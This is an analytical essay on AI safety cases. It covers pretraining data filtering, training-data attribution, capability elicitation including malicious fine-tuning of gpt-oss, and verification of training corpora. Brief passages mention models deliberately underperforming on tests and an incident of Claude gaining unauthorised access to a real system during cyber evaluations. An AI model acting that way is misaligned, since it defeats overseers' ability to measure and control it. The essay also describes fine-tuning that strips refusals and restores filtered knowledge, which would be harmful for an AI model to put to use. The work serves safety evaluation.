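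Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering cut performance on WMDP questions by 33% "relative compared to a random baseline". In raw accuracy, the score went from 33.7% to 30.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right and the filtered one 308, and a model that guessed would get 250. The 33% comes from counting only the part of the score above guessing:

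(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The same calculation for the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* makes the results easier to compare, although the models and questions differ.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of the above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | All |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
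| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's error rate can mislead. They compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models. A large model with instructions about what to flag did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a smaller classifier that scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check, the filter failed: the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. A filtering record should therefore give error rates on real documents from the corpus.

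Filtering seems to work best on broad areas of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for niche scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains than for narrower behaviours. This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of one dangerous procedure and keep the rest of its knowledge of biology.

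### How long the effect lasts

Knowledge that a filter keeps out of a model can still be easy to add back with further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models against this attack, called adversarial fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

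O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect collecting good data to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would face that obstacle only for material that isn't already public.

Filtering did little to stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtering record therefore can't support an inability claim when users supply their own papers or the model can search the web. Adding a null attribution result to the record doesn't help, because it has the same limitation.

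Two later studies examined what happens as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a harmless page with two medical sentences would lose only those sentences. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to ability in ordinary biology.

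The effect grew with scale. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered model. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold could make up for a bad classifier, but it would also remove more harmless text.

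Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on specialised biology models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, with viral proteins removed from the training data. One test measured the correlation between the models' ranking of mutations and the ranking in laboratory results. Filtering lowered that correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, and left it almost unchanged for other proteins.

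Filtering lowers the scores of larger models more, but only relative to unfiltered models of the same size. Filtered models still improved with size, gaining 0.071 on the viral test from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.196 for unfiltered models. An inability claim is about how capable the model is, so a widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models doesn't prove that the filtered model is safe.

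Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that restoring the lost performance at 3 billion parameters takes only $47–79 of computing time. The estimate excludes the cost of finding suitable data, but protein data is mostly public. They trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm. Still, if the safety case covers people who can obtain and retrain the model, a developer should not treat filtering as a lasting barrier.

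These results give another reason not to judge a filter by how much data it removes. In the 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but the increase in error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. One family of viruses accounted for most of the damage in the largest model. The record should therefore break down both the removals and the test results by category, since an average can hide categories in which the filter did almost nothing.

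### Why Anthropic does not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted that if a model doesn't know the dangerous material, nobody can extract it with a jailbreak or by stealing the model. But Anthropic had found that removing only directly relevant information had relatively small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became far less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

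A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that Anthropic had left out the details needed to judge this, and asked how elaborate the filter was and whether Anthropic had run the broad experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. The team member also asked whether Anthropic had replaced what it removed with harmless biology, which the team had found prevents most of the damage to ordinary knowledge. To avoid the loss of usefulness, the team member suggested, a developer could train a general model on filtered data, then train a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered scientists. Other readers noticed that several of Wei's points were predictions, not results.

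The published evidence supports Wei on two of the three points. A fall of 2.9 percentage points is a small effect, and the *Deep Ignorance* models succeeded when supplied with passages, which is the weakness Wei expects tools to expose. The third point, about usefulness, is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues saw little damage to general knowledge, but their models were weak to begin with, and a researcher who depends on a frontier model for advanced virology would notice losses that do not show up on a school-level biology test.

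Anthropic has since tested a cheaper way to get two versions of a model. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method, GRAM, which Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module learns from the text. The developer can later delete the module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. Deleting it worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

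Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and has tested it only by measuring how well models predict text. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. With GRAM, one training run produces both the model in the safety case and a matching model that has the sensitive knowledge, so an evaluator can check claim (b) without relying on a smaller stand-in. But someone still has to label the text. If a virology document is left unlabeled, the rest of the network learns from it, and deleting the module does not remove that knowledge.

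### What attribution can add to the record

Filters usually remove text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a model the skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limitation in their own classifier and suggest filtering by influence as a possible next step. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English pages. A filter that removed French documents would have kept those pages.

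*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that tracing risky capabilities to particular examples could help developers choose safer pretraining data. To check an existing filter with attribution, a developer can train a comparison model on the unfiltered data, score each document's influence on the dangerous-capability test, and see which of the most influential ones the filter would have removed.

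| | Filter removes the document | Filter keeps the document |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | The filter caught something that mattered | Possible gap: reviewers should read these first |
| Low influence | A false alarm, or one of many documents that teach the same thing | Probably harmless, subject to the method's miss rate |

Suppose the developer takes the 10,000 documents with the highest attribution scores. A filter that removes 8.42% of the corpus would catch about 842 of them by chance. If it catches 7,000, the overlap is about eight times what chance would predict. The other 3,000 are useful because they give reviewers a short list of documents the filter may have missed, from a corpus far too large to read.

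The developer should then remove those 3,000 documents, along with close paraphrases, and retrain a small model. If the test score falls by more than it does after removing 3,000 random documents, the filter has a real gap. The retraining confirms this even if the attribution method is weak. But a weak method may also miss gaps, so attribution is much more useful for showing that a filter failed than for showing that it worked.

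Developers can run the same check by category. If a filter removes papers on six topics, scoring the comparison model's data would show which of the six had much influence on the test, and whether another kind of document had more. Because many papers may contain the same information, developers should score each topic as a group and confirm the largest effects by retraining.

Some evidence suggests that influence finds examples that reading the content would miss. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Filtering by influence worked better than filtering by a rubric that rated how wrong and how assertive each example was. The study could not explain what made the influential examples special, and the top examples differed between models. In one version of their toxicity test, Jiao and colleagues removed 30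 training examples and retrained the model. The retrained model was safer when they chose the examples by attribution than when they used a leading content classifier. Kowal and colleagues also tried keeping the influential examples instead of removing them. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of a mixed dataset could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of it.

These results are encouraging, but they come from fine-tuning and mostly concern how models behave rather than what they know. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works differently for the two, because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, unlike a tendency such as toxicity. Attribution's success at finding examples that make a model behave badly is therefore limited evidence that it can find the ones that teach a protocol.

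Documents that contain no dangerous knowledge can also have high influence. O'Brien and colleagues tried training their filtered models on deliberately false biology to make the filtered-out knowledge harder to restore, but the models' scores on the dangerous-biology test often went up. They think this was probably because text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Attribution might correctly rank such documents as highly influential on the test score, in which case a reviewer would have found a flaw in the test rather than in the filter.

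### The biosecurity experiment in Bergson

Quirke and colleagues provide the closest published example of checking attribution against a filtering record. The filtered model in their biosecurity experiment was the strict version from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them hazardous text from the WMDP papers, the same collection that O'Brien and colleagues had used to build the filter. The fine-tuning data therefore consisted mostly of the kind of text that the filter had kept out of the model's earlier training.

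Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss on the harder WMDP-Bio questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

The ratio is impressive, but the change in loss is modest. If the loss is the usual average of log probabilities, a rise of 0.062 multiplies the typical probability of a right answer by e^−0.062, or 0.94. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 40% would give it 37.6% after this rise, compared with 39.9% after random removal. So the method clearly identified tokens that mattered more than most, but the model still learned nearly everything from the remaining 90%.

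Random removal is also a weak baseline. A developer who already has a filter needs to know whether attribution finds anything that the filter doesn't, so the comparison should be with removing tokens chosen by keywords or by a classifier. A document filter would have flagged most of the text in this dataset, so it could not have been a useful baseline, but a token-level classifier might have been.

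A safety case needs three things that the experiment did not test:

- **Pretraining.** Quirke and colleagues traced a short fine-tuning run that trained only a small set of added parameters. MAGIC is far less dependable over a long run from scratch.
- **A null result.** With so much hazardous text to find, the experiment cannot show how often the method would miss a few relevant documents among hundreds of millions.
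- **Real hazards.** The questions and papers are stand-ins that experts chose because they are fairly harmless. Knowing the answers is some way from being able to carry out a dangerous procedure.

A more useful experiment for claim (b) would apply attribution to the strictly filtered model without fine-tuning it. That model still scored about ten percentage points above chance on multiple-choice questions, and attribution could help explain why. If it pointed to ordinary quiz questions, and removing them from the training data brought the score down to chance, the explanation that the model relies on test-taking tricks would look much stronger. If it pointed to virology pages that the keyword search had let through, the filter would need fixing.

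### When the filter and the attribution share a list

The filter, the capability test and the attribution query in the Bergson experiment also all draw on WMDP, a problem that more accurate methods would not solve. The WMDP papers supplied the filter's keywords and many of the examples that trained its classifier. Experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions from some of the same papers, and those questions served as the capability test and later as the attribution query. This is sensible for research, because everyone is working on the same well-defined target, but in a safety case it means that all the evidence leaves out anything WMDP doesn't cover.

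Suppose a risk model has 20 dangerous topics and the developer's list covers 15 of them. The filter catches 98% of the documents on those 15 topics, the filtered model scores at chance on questions about them, and attribution finds no remaining documents that help it answer. These results are correct and agree with each other, but all three leave out the other five topics. If every topic has the same number of documents, the filter's true detection rate is 98% × 15/20, or 73.5%, and a reviewer couldn't tell this from the three results.

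An evaluator should count this kind of agreement as much less than three independent results, even though a developer may sincerely present it as corroboration. The overlap can be hard to spot because developers seldom say where their lists came from. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents that answered WMDP questions, then also used WMDP questions to test the filtered model. A reviewer who saw only the classifiers' high F1 score and the model's lower test score would not know that both depended on the same benchmark.

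Language and format can create the same blind spot even when no topic is left out. *Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier only on English text. If a developer filtered a multilingual corpus with such a classifier and wrote every attribution query in English, both the filter and the queries might miss a procedure that appears only in another language. Diagrams, tables and code pose a similar risk if the filter and the queries cover only prose.

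The filtering record should therefore name the source of every keyword, training label, test question and attribution query, so that reviewers can see where they overlap. The developer can also measure how much the filter's performance depends on the list of dangers used to build it. WMDP-Bio divides its questions into six topics, so a developer could build the filter from five of them, measure the share of documents on the sixth that it catches, and repeat this for each topic. If detection falls from 98% to 60% on the omitted topic, the 98% figure applies only to listed dangers.

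An outside expert should write the attribution queries from the steps of the risk model, without seeing the filter's keywords or the developer's test questions. The queries should include some topics that the filter was never meant to cover. If they lead to documents that passed the filter, the developer has found a gap while there is still time to remove the documents and train again.

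## Using attribution alongside capability elicitation

Filtering records and influence scores describe a model's training data, but an inability claim is about what the model can do. Capability elicitation tests this directly, on the dangerous task or a safer substitute. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) contrasts this direct approach with an indirect one, in which the developer shows that the model lacks a skill the dangerous task requires. Google DeepMind took the indirect approach for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly, and used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

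Attribution supports the claim less directly than either approach, because it concerns only where an ability came from. A developer who knows exactly which documents a model learned virology from still has to test how good the model is at it. Once they have tested that thoroughly, they can decide whether the model is too dangerous without knowing which documents were responsible.

Elicitation gives stronger evidence that a model can do a task than that it can't. When a model fails, the testers know only that their prompts, tools and budget weren't enough. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, treat a low score on a biology benchmark as a good sign and a high score as ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit the capability,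 and Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive not to test too hard.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most detailed public inability arguments in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and train further. OpenAI could not rely on refusals or monitoring, because a user could remove both, so it had to ask how dangerous the model would be after a capable attacker had retrained it. The model is now well behind the frontier, but its release is still a useful example of how to combine the different kinds of evidence.

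OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) combines three kinds of evidence. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, ran its ordinary capability tests on the finished model, and then trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this last step malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who could not train a similar model from scratch.

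The first stage of malicious fine-tuning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to work with a web browser. The training data included public biology question sets, tasks written with experts, and laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a terminal and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

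Removing refusals raised scores substantially on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A reviewer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model didn't know the material.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
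|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making biological weapons | 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

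OpenAI's threshold for concern was the High level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which is close to Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so Wallace and colleagues used it as their main comparison. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology benchmarks. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the two models performed similarly on average across its four tests.

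In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of raising the cyber scores, and none added more than four points.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also argued that existing open models came close to matching it in biology. That argument concerns how much risk the release would add and would not support an inability claim by itself.

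### What METR questioned

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the fine-tuning method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests METR considered, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important for rating a model below High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. METR also wanted the fine-tuning data to resemble ProtocolQA more closely, which led OpenAI to add the protocols with inserted errors. The model still fell short of the experts, and the result was more convincing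 because the testers had trained it on the skill it lacked.

OpenAI did not fully resolve METR's complaint about the threshold. METR had asked for clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR counts five of its urgent recommendations as implemented and this one as partly addressed. An outside reader can therefore see that the fine-tuned model failed two tests, but not what would have happened if it had passed one.

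### Where attribution would have fitted

OpenAI offered no attribution results for gpt-oss. Such results could have helped most in determining whether the filtered documents would have made the model more capable, which the other evidence left open.

Besides filtering, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The cut seems to have had little effect, but this comparison does not isolate the filter, and two separately trained models may differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed might have raised its abilities beyond what reinforcement learning achieved.

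Attribution on a small comparison model trained on unfiltered data could have shown which of the removed documents helped with fixing protocols. OpenAI could then have trained gpt-oss on those documents and repeated the tests. Training gpt-oss on everything the filter had removed would have been a more direct test, so attribution would have been worthwhile only if the removed material was too large or too mixed to use in full.

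Attribution might also have improved the fine-tuning. The researchers knew the model was weakest at debugging protocols but had to guess which training examples would help. Influence scores from a short fine-tuning run, where attribution is most accurate, could have pointed to the useful examples, and the researchers could then have made more like them.

A null attribution result would almost certainly not have changed the decision, because the fine-tuned model had already scored below o3 and the result would only have made OpenAI slightly more confident. A finding of strong support could have changed the decision, but only by leading to further training that pushed the model's test scores above OpenAI's threshold.

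Compute was another obstacle. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, and MAGIC would have needed three to five times as many for each query. OpenAI also limited reviewers to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add evaluations and that it could carry out in 14 business days. A small attribution study to choose fine-tuning data might have met those conditions, but an analysis of the whole pretraining corpus would not have.

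Attribution would probably have added little for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. A null result on cybersecurity texts would have been little evidence about whether a better agent could use the same knowledge.

### Telling weak ability from weak testing

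Anthropic's September 2026 judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, also depends on how well people tested the model. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed with the conclusion but found three weaknesses in the testing. The human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, the model may have had too small a budget on one automated task, and Anthropic reported no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk before release.

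The small number of experts matters because they disagreed. Anthropic had them rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemistry experts found the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it 0. With so few raters, a reviewer can't tell whether the third expert noticed a serious weakness or got poor results from a capable model.

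Anthropic says another limitation modestly reduces its confidence. Most participants used an earlier version of the model, trained to help without refusing. Its weaknesses may have been more pronounced than the released model's, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also says better prompting and software fixed some of the failures, but gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted despite sustained effort. If that is right, it supports the inability claim better than the ratings do, because it describes what happened when testers tried harder.

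The budget concern involves a task in which the model predicts how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and then designs new ones. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times more resources, based partly on researcher pay of $150–250 an hour and a token cost of $50.

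Mythos 5.1 nevertheless beat 90% of the human participants at prediction. Anthropic also tested it separately with two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The improvement shows that the basic test had not reached the model's limit, but not how much the budget mattered, because the model also had more information. This does not overturn the judgement on CB-2, since Anthropic treats the RNA task as an early indicator and relies mainly on the human exercises.

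Similar doubts remain for newer models. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 later in September, citing several of the same weaknesses, and did the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. In its exercises with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but teams also had significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. Mowshowitz doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

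Attribution cannot fix most of these problems. It can't show whether three chemists are representative, and a developer's own influence scores can't replace an outside assessment. If the token budget is small, raising it is a better fix than attribution. Eight attempts at the RNA task with ten times the tokens would cost about $4,000 at the price the reviewers cite, far less than a serious attribution study.

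Attribution could help testers choose what to ask. Experts who have only a few days with a model will explore the topics they know. If influence scores suggested that the model had learned a lot about a technique nobody had tried, the developer could bring in someone who knew that technique. Finding no such technique could also slightly reduce the worry that testers had missed some specific knowledge.

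A model may also underperform on purpose, for example because it recognises that it is being tested, and a null attribution result does not rule this out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists deliberate underperformance as an open defeater that is serious for an inability argument but irrelevant to an argument based on control. Anthropic looked for signs of it in samples of Mythos 5.1's test transcripts and found none that would have affected the results.

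### The four combinations

The evaluator's next step depends on both whether testers find the dangerous capability and whether attribution finds training material that supports it.

| | Attribution finds strong support | Attribution finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers find the capability** | Reject the inability claim. Use the sources to plan a safer successor. | Reject the inability claim. Investigate what the attribution missed. |
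| **Testers do not find it** | Test harder, starting with the topics that attribution names. | Accept the claim if the testing is strong enough by itself. Count the null result as modest extra support. |

If a model demonstrates a capability in testing but attribution finds no support for it in the training data, the test result overrides the attribution result, however accurate the attribution method. The evaluator should first check that the success is genuine, because a model can find an answer online or exploit a faulty grader. In some of its biology tests, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and checked for cheating with a classifier followed by human review.

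The conflict is still worth explaining. The method may have missed the relevant documents, the model may have combined general knowledge in a new way, or the capability may come from something the model read during the test. Wallace and colleagues credit most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. If the null result also appears elsewhere in the safety case, the evaluator should reconsider it there too, since the method has failed on a known capability.

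If elicitation finds the capability and attribution finds training data that supports it, the inability claim again fails, and the developer needs safeguards or a different model. The developer can also use the influence scores to help choose which data to remove before training a successor.

A developer might object that the sources are leaked test answers, so the capability isn't real. The evaluator should ask for new questions instead of debating the influence scores. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench shows how to write them. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that weren't available online, introduced errors, and asked how to fix them. If the model does as well on such questions as on the old ones, leaked answers don't explain its score.

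Attribution is most useful when it finds support for a capability that elicitation has not found, because it gives the evaluator a specific reason to doubt the low score. Suppose a model solves 2 of 50 tasks involving industrial controllers, and attribution finds strong support for the correct answers in training documents about one make of controller. The evaluator could write 50 new tasks about that make and 50 about another make for which attribution found little support. Testers would then give the model better tools, a larger token budget and some fine-tuning, with equal effort on both sets.

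- If the model now solves 15 tasks on the named make and 3 on the other, attribution has probably pointed to an ability that the first test missed.
- If it solves 15 on both, the first test was too weak everywhere, and the topics that attribution named made no difference.
- If it still solves only 2 or 3 on each, the documents may have taught the model the vocabulary without the skill, or the attribution may be a false alarm. The low score is now more convincing than before.

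Without the second set of tasks, the evaluator could not tell the first two explanations apart. The testers should also record how much fine-tuning they used, because enough of it can teach a model a skill it didn't have, as the experiments on restoring filtered knowledge showed. If a few dozen examples are enough to produce the skill, the model probably had most of it already. If it takes millions of tokens, the safety case has to consider whether the expected attacker could do that much fine-tuning.

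Attribution will always rank some document highest, so the developer and evaluator should agree beforehand on what counts as strong support and how much extra testing it will trigger. Otherwise the developer could dismiss an awkward result as noise, or the evaluator could keep demanding new tests. The topics that attribution identifies should only add to the original test plan. Current methods miss many planted documents, so a developer who tested only those topics would leave many others unexamined.

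When neither elicitation nor attribution finds evidence of the capability, the developer has the best outcome, but the evaluator should first judge the elicitation testing without relying on the null attribution result. For an open-weight model, the testing should include fine-tuning by people as capable as the expected attacker. For a model available only through the developer's service, it should match what users can do there, including any tools they can connect. If a reviewer identifies an obvious way to raise the score, such as a larger token budget, the developer should try it before using attribution to argue that it wouldn't matter.

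Even a strong result in this category becomes outdated, because better software around a model can make it more capable. OpenAI notes that its cyber scores for gpt-oss are probably lower bounds, since such software could raise them. The software doesn't change the training data, so repeating the attribution would give the same null result even though the model's practical abilities had increased. The evaluator should therefore schedule new elicitation tests, and run them sooner if better tools appear.

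## Independent reproduction and access to the training data

Anyone with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but repeating an attribution analysis also requires the training data, the saved checkpoints and the training code, which developers seldom share with outsiders. An evaluator who gets none of these has to take a null result on trust.

### Four levels of reproduction

An evaluator can reproduce an attribution result at four levels, each of which can catch mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

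| Level | What it can rule out | What the developer must hand over | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the developer's code | Wrong settings, arithmetic mistakes, misreported scores | Code and settings, final checkpoint, optimiser statistics, the scored data or its index | The original analysis again, or much less for a sample |
| 2. Run a second method on the same data | Faults peculiar to one method or program | The same, plus intermediate checkpoints and learning rates for SOURCE | About six EK-FAC runs for SOURCE with six checkpoints |
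| 3. Use queries and planted documents that the evaluator chose | Convenient queries, an unmeasured miss rate | A way to run new queries on the corpus index, and permission to add documents before training | Little per query with an index; three to five training runs per query with MAGIC |
| 4. Retrain smaller models with and without the flagged data | Scores that do not reflect cause and effect | The documents themselves, the training code and the data order | About 1,700 GPU-hours for 20 small models |

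Rerunning the code mostly catches careless mistakes, and it need not take much work. If 1% of the stored scores are wrong, an evaluator who recomputes a random 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Open tools make reruns easier. Bergson, the library from Quirke and colleagues, keeps an analysis's settings in a short, readable file and saves the output of every step, so another group could repeat the run. But a rerun repeats the developer's bad choices, so a query that gave every document a score of zero the first time will do so again.

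A second method helps only if it finds documents that the first one misses. Suppose each of two methods misses 40% of planted documents. Together they miss only 16% if their misses are unrelated, but still 40% if they miss the same documents. TrackStar and EK-FAC both leave out the course of training, so they probably miss some of the same documents. SOURCE takes the course of training into account, so it would be a better second method to use with either.

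The intermediate checkpoints that SOURCE needs take up little storage. For a model with 30 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the parameters take up 120 gigabytes and the two running averages that AdamW maintains take up another 240. Six such checkpoints need about 2.2 terabytes. MAGIC needs more, even in a version Quirke and colleagues added, whose storage grows with the square root of the number of training steps. For 100,000 steps, that version needs roughly 316 saved states, or 114 terabytes. Security is a greater obstacle than storage, since anyone who copies a checkpoint has the model. Evaluators will probably have to work on the developer's machines.

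At the third level, the developer can run the evaluator's queries and return the scores and the text of the top documents, so the evaluator doesn't have to see the whole corpus. The evaluator should send the queries only after the developer has frozen the index, so that nobody can remove an awkward dataset after seeing them. Bergson includes a set of synthetic facts for testing how well a method finds the documents that state them. Because the set is public, a developer could tune a method to it, so an evaluator still needs private planted documents.

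Retraining small models takes relatively little compute. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 83 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Training ten models with the flagged data and ten without it would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of 0.9 points, so an effect of one point would be hard to tell from chance.

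After a null result, the developer has flagged nothing, so the evaluator has to choose which documents to remove. Good candidates are the highest-ranked documents below the threshold and any that a separate classifier links to the hazard. If removing them clearly lowers a small model's score on a test it can partly pass, the method missed documents that matter, at least at that scale.

### Whether the corpus shown is the corpus used

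All four levels rely on the developer's account of the training data. If the model was also trained on a dataset missing from the index, every check could succeed even though the null result was false.

A developer collecting its training data for an audit could easily overlook a dataset. Anthropic made a similar mistake with evaluation transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts that it should have included, and Anthropic found them only while assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident of unauthorised access to a real system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

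A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from changing its account later. The developer computes a hash, or short code, for each document. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash. The developer then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The root is typically 32 bytes long, and changing, adding or removing any document changes it. The developer gives the root to the evaluator before training starts.

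To prove later that a document belongs to the committed corpus, the developer reveals the document and one hash for each level of the tree. For 400 million documents, that takes 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If the developer sorted the hashes before building the tree, it can also prove that a file is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the file's hash would fall between. But this proof covers only that exact file. Changing one comma changes the hash, so the developer could truthfully prove that a dangerous manual is absent while the corpus contains a copy with one comma changed.

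A commitment doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check in which the developer keeps checkpoints and the data order, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to forge these records with little compute.

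*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for checking what data a model was trained on. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. The verifier then relies on a model temporarily fitting a document unusually well soon after training on it. If a document appeared in a given stretch of training, the next checkpoint should show this effect. The protocol's checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

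Small additions of undeclared data are harder to catch. If a developer used undeclared data in only one of 1,000 stretches of training, a verifier who repeats 30 of them at random has only a 3% chance of including that one. The repeated run also won't match the original exactly, because processors round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies.

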